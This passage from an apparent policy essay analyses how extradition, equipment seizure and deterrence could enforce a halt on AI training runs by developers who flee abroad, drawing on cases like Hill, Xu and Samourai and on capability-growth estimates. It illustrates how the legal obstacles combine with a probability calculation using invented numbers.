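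A training run can also continue for a while without its engineer. Large runs break down often, because a cluster with thousands of chips nearly always has a faulty one, but software handles most of the repairs. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, only three of which needed significant manual work. If the police arrested the engineer, the run could plausibly continue for days or weeks before it hit a problem that needed her.

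Whether the run continues after her arrest depends on who is left. If she alone knows the passwords and understands the code, the run stalls at the first serious fault, but if five people share the work, the other four can probably manage. Arresting the executive might also stop the run, because he signs the contracts and a cloud company that doesn't get paid will switch off the machines, though he could have paid in advance.

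An interrupted training run also doesn't have to start over. The training program regularly saves a copy of the half-trained model, called a checkpoint, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. A colleague who has the latest checkpoint can resume from it on other machines. If B releases the engineer after 60 days because A's papers did not arrive in time, she may have lost only those 60 days.

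For these reasons A should ask B to seize the equipment along with the person. Police took 27 electronic devices from Hill in Portugal and, at the request of the United States, 50 items from Wang in Singapore. Devices like these might hold the checkpoint or the passwords to where it is stored, although encryption could make them useless. The computers that run the training matter even more, and they may be in a third country that has no dispute with A, as Samourai's were in Iceland. A court there could order the data center to disconnect them without ruling on extradition, but it may lack a legal basis to do so if defying a halt order is not a crime in that country.

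### Deterring the next team

An extradition can also discourage other people from leaving. American officials make this claim when they secure an extradition. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese state-sponsored contract hacker extradited from Italy* quotes a senior FBI official warning that other hackers who work for the Chinese government "face the same risk" as Xu.

The risk of arrest is small, though, and a hacker who stays in China can reasonably expect to avoid it. Police arrested Xu in Milan four years after his alleged hacking ended in June 2021. His co-defendant, Zhang Yu, remains at large, as do two people charged alongside Petrov. *U.S. Conducts Rare Extradition of Alleged Chinese Cyber Spy* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, points out that the Justice Department has charged many Chinese hackers but has convicted only one Chinese intelligence officer extradited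 on hacking charges. FDD wants a more aggressive policy toward Chinese hacking, so the point suits its argument, but the Justice Department's account of Zhang is consistent with it.

Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the chance of being caught than to the length of the sentence. A halt statute with a 20-year maximum is therefore a weak deterrent if A has no realistic way to reach anyone in a haven. It deters only people who expect to be within reach of A or its partners at some point.

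Many people do expect that, and the Samourai arrests seem to have quickly influenced some of them. Eight days later, the company behind Wasabi Wallet, a rival mixing service, announced it would stop coordinating its users' transactions. The makers of another bitcoin app, Phoenix, withdrew it from American app stores at about the same time, citing recent statements by US authorities. No court had convicted anyone, and Hill was still in Portugal. These companies had customers and reputations to protect, as most AI companies do.

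A prosecution would therefore probably deter the people around a fugitive project more than its two founders. An engineer with elderly parents in A or a cloud company with American customers might decline to take part. The founders have already accepted the risk of prison by leaving, and if they believe strongly in what they are doing, the arrest of another team may only make them more careful about where they travel.

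Deterrence has a large advantage over the other effects because it can work before a run starts. But to deter developers, A has to have the statute in place before they book their flights. Even then, the first team to defy a halt order will have no earlier prosecution to learn from.

### Ten months of AI progress

Whether a delay is long depends on how quickly the technology changes in the meantime. One common measure is the time horizon, the length of task an AI model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the horizon for 80% success was doubling every 4.2 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

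At four months per doubling, the delays in the table look like this:

| Case of similar length | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill, uncontested | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 times |
| Xu, contested | 10 | 2.5 | 6 times |
| Shevlyakov, rounded up | 30 | 7.5 | 180 times |

Suppose that when B arrests the executive, the best models can handle a task that takes a person four hours. On this trend, they could handle a task of about three working days ten months later, and one of about four months of full-time work after 30 months. If A tried the executive at that point, the model he was charged with training would be long obsolete.

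This comparison has weaknesses. The trend describes the best models from the richest companies, which have enormous numbers of chips and thousands of staff. Two fugitives with rented machines and frozen bank accounts would probably fall behind it. The trend might also slow if A's halt applied to every company in A and other countries did the same. METR, the research organization that developed the time horizon, warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Nobody can say with confidence that a model with twice the measured horizon is twice as dangerous.

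For a single training run, it makes more sense to compare the length of the extradition with the time the run has left. If the run has 29 days left, even a surrender as fast as Hill's would come too late, and so would the average contested surrender inside the EU. If it has nine and a half months left, an extradition as fast as Hill's would leave most of the run unfinished, while one as slow as Xu's would come just after the run ended. A contest as long as Lynch's would give the developers time to finish several runs.

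If the engineer returns for trial three years after the run, better chips and methods will probably let someone else train the same model for much less money. Her trial could still punish her and discourage others, but it would have little effect on whether such a model exists.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation with invented numbers helps show how the obstacles combine.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a wanted developer is in a country willing to cooperate with A. If she is, there is an 80% chance that police arrest her, and after an arrest there is a 50% chance that no legal or political bar prevents her surrender. Her chance of returning is then

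0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20, or 20%.

Suppose the project needs five people, and each has a 20% chance of being returned, independently of the others. The chance that at least one returns is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, while the chance that all five return is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. A could therefore probably put at least one of them on trial, but would almost certainly not get the whole team.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because colleagues who leave together usually go to the same place. If B is a haven, it protects all five. Their legal defenses would overlap as well, since a ruling that defying a halt order is not a crime in B would free everyone. If the country and the legal outcome are the same for all five, and only the arrests are independent, the results change a great deal:

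| What the five people share | At least one returns | All five return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 0.03% |
| Country and legal outcome | 25% | 8% |
| Country, legal outcome and arrest | 20% | 20% |

Real cases fall in between. Xu traveled to Italy, but Zhang did not. Rodriguez was in Pennsylvania when Hill was in Lisbon, so American police could arrest Rodriguez without extradition. Two of Dotcom's colleagues were in New Zealand with him and faced the same American charges, but they pleaded guilty and served their sentences there, so even people in the same country and the same case can have different outcomes. One arrest can also change the odds for everyone else. The others may stay at home once they hear of it, but the person in custody may tell A where they are.

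The individual estimates are also debatable. The 50% chance of surrender after arrest is close to the EU's 58%, but the EU figure comes mostly from ordinary crimes between countries that trust each other's courts. If B has no law matching A's halt order, 10% might be more realistic, which would cut the chance of one person's return to 4%. If B had passed such a law and signed an agreement with A, the chance of surrender after arrest could be well above 50%.

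An arrest is more likely than a return because A does not have to overcome every legal bar first. With the original numbers, each developer has a 40% chance of arrest. If the arrests are independent, police have a 92% chance of arresting at least one of the five developers but only a 1% chance of arresting them all. If all five are in the same country, those chances become 50% and 16%. Whom A needs to catch depends on how the team works. If one person holds the passwords and nobody else can fix the code, A needs to catch only that person. If any two of the five could finish the run, A needs to catch at least four.

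None of these figures accounts for a deadline. Suppose the run has three months left, and only one in ten of the people who eventually return do so within three months, as Hill did. Each developer's chance of returning in time falls from 20% to 2%. Even if the five developers' outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one is back in A before the run ends is under 10%. If only one returned, the other four would still have the checkpoint.
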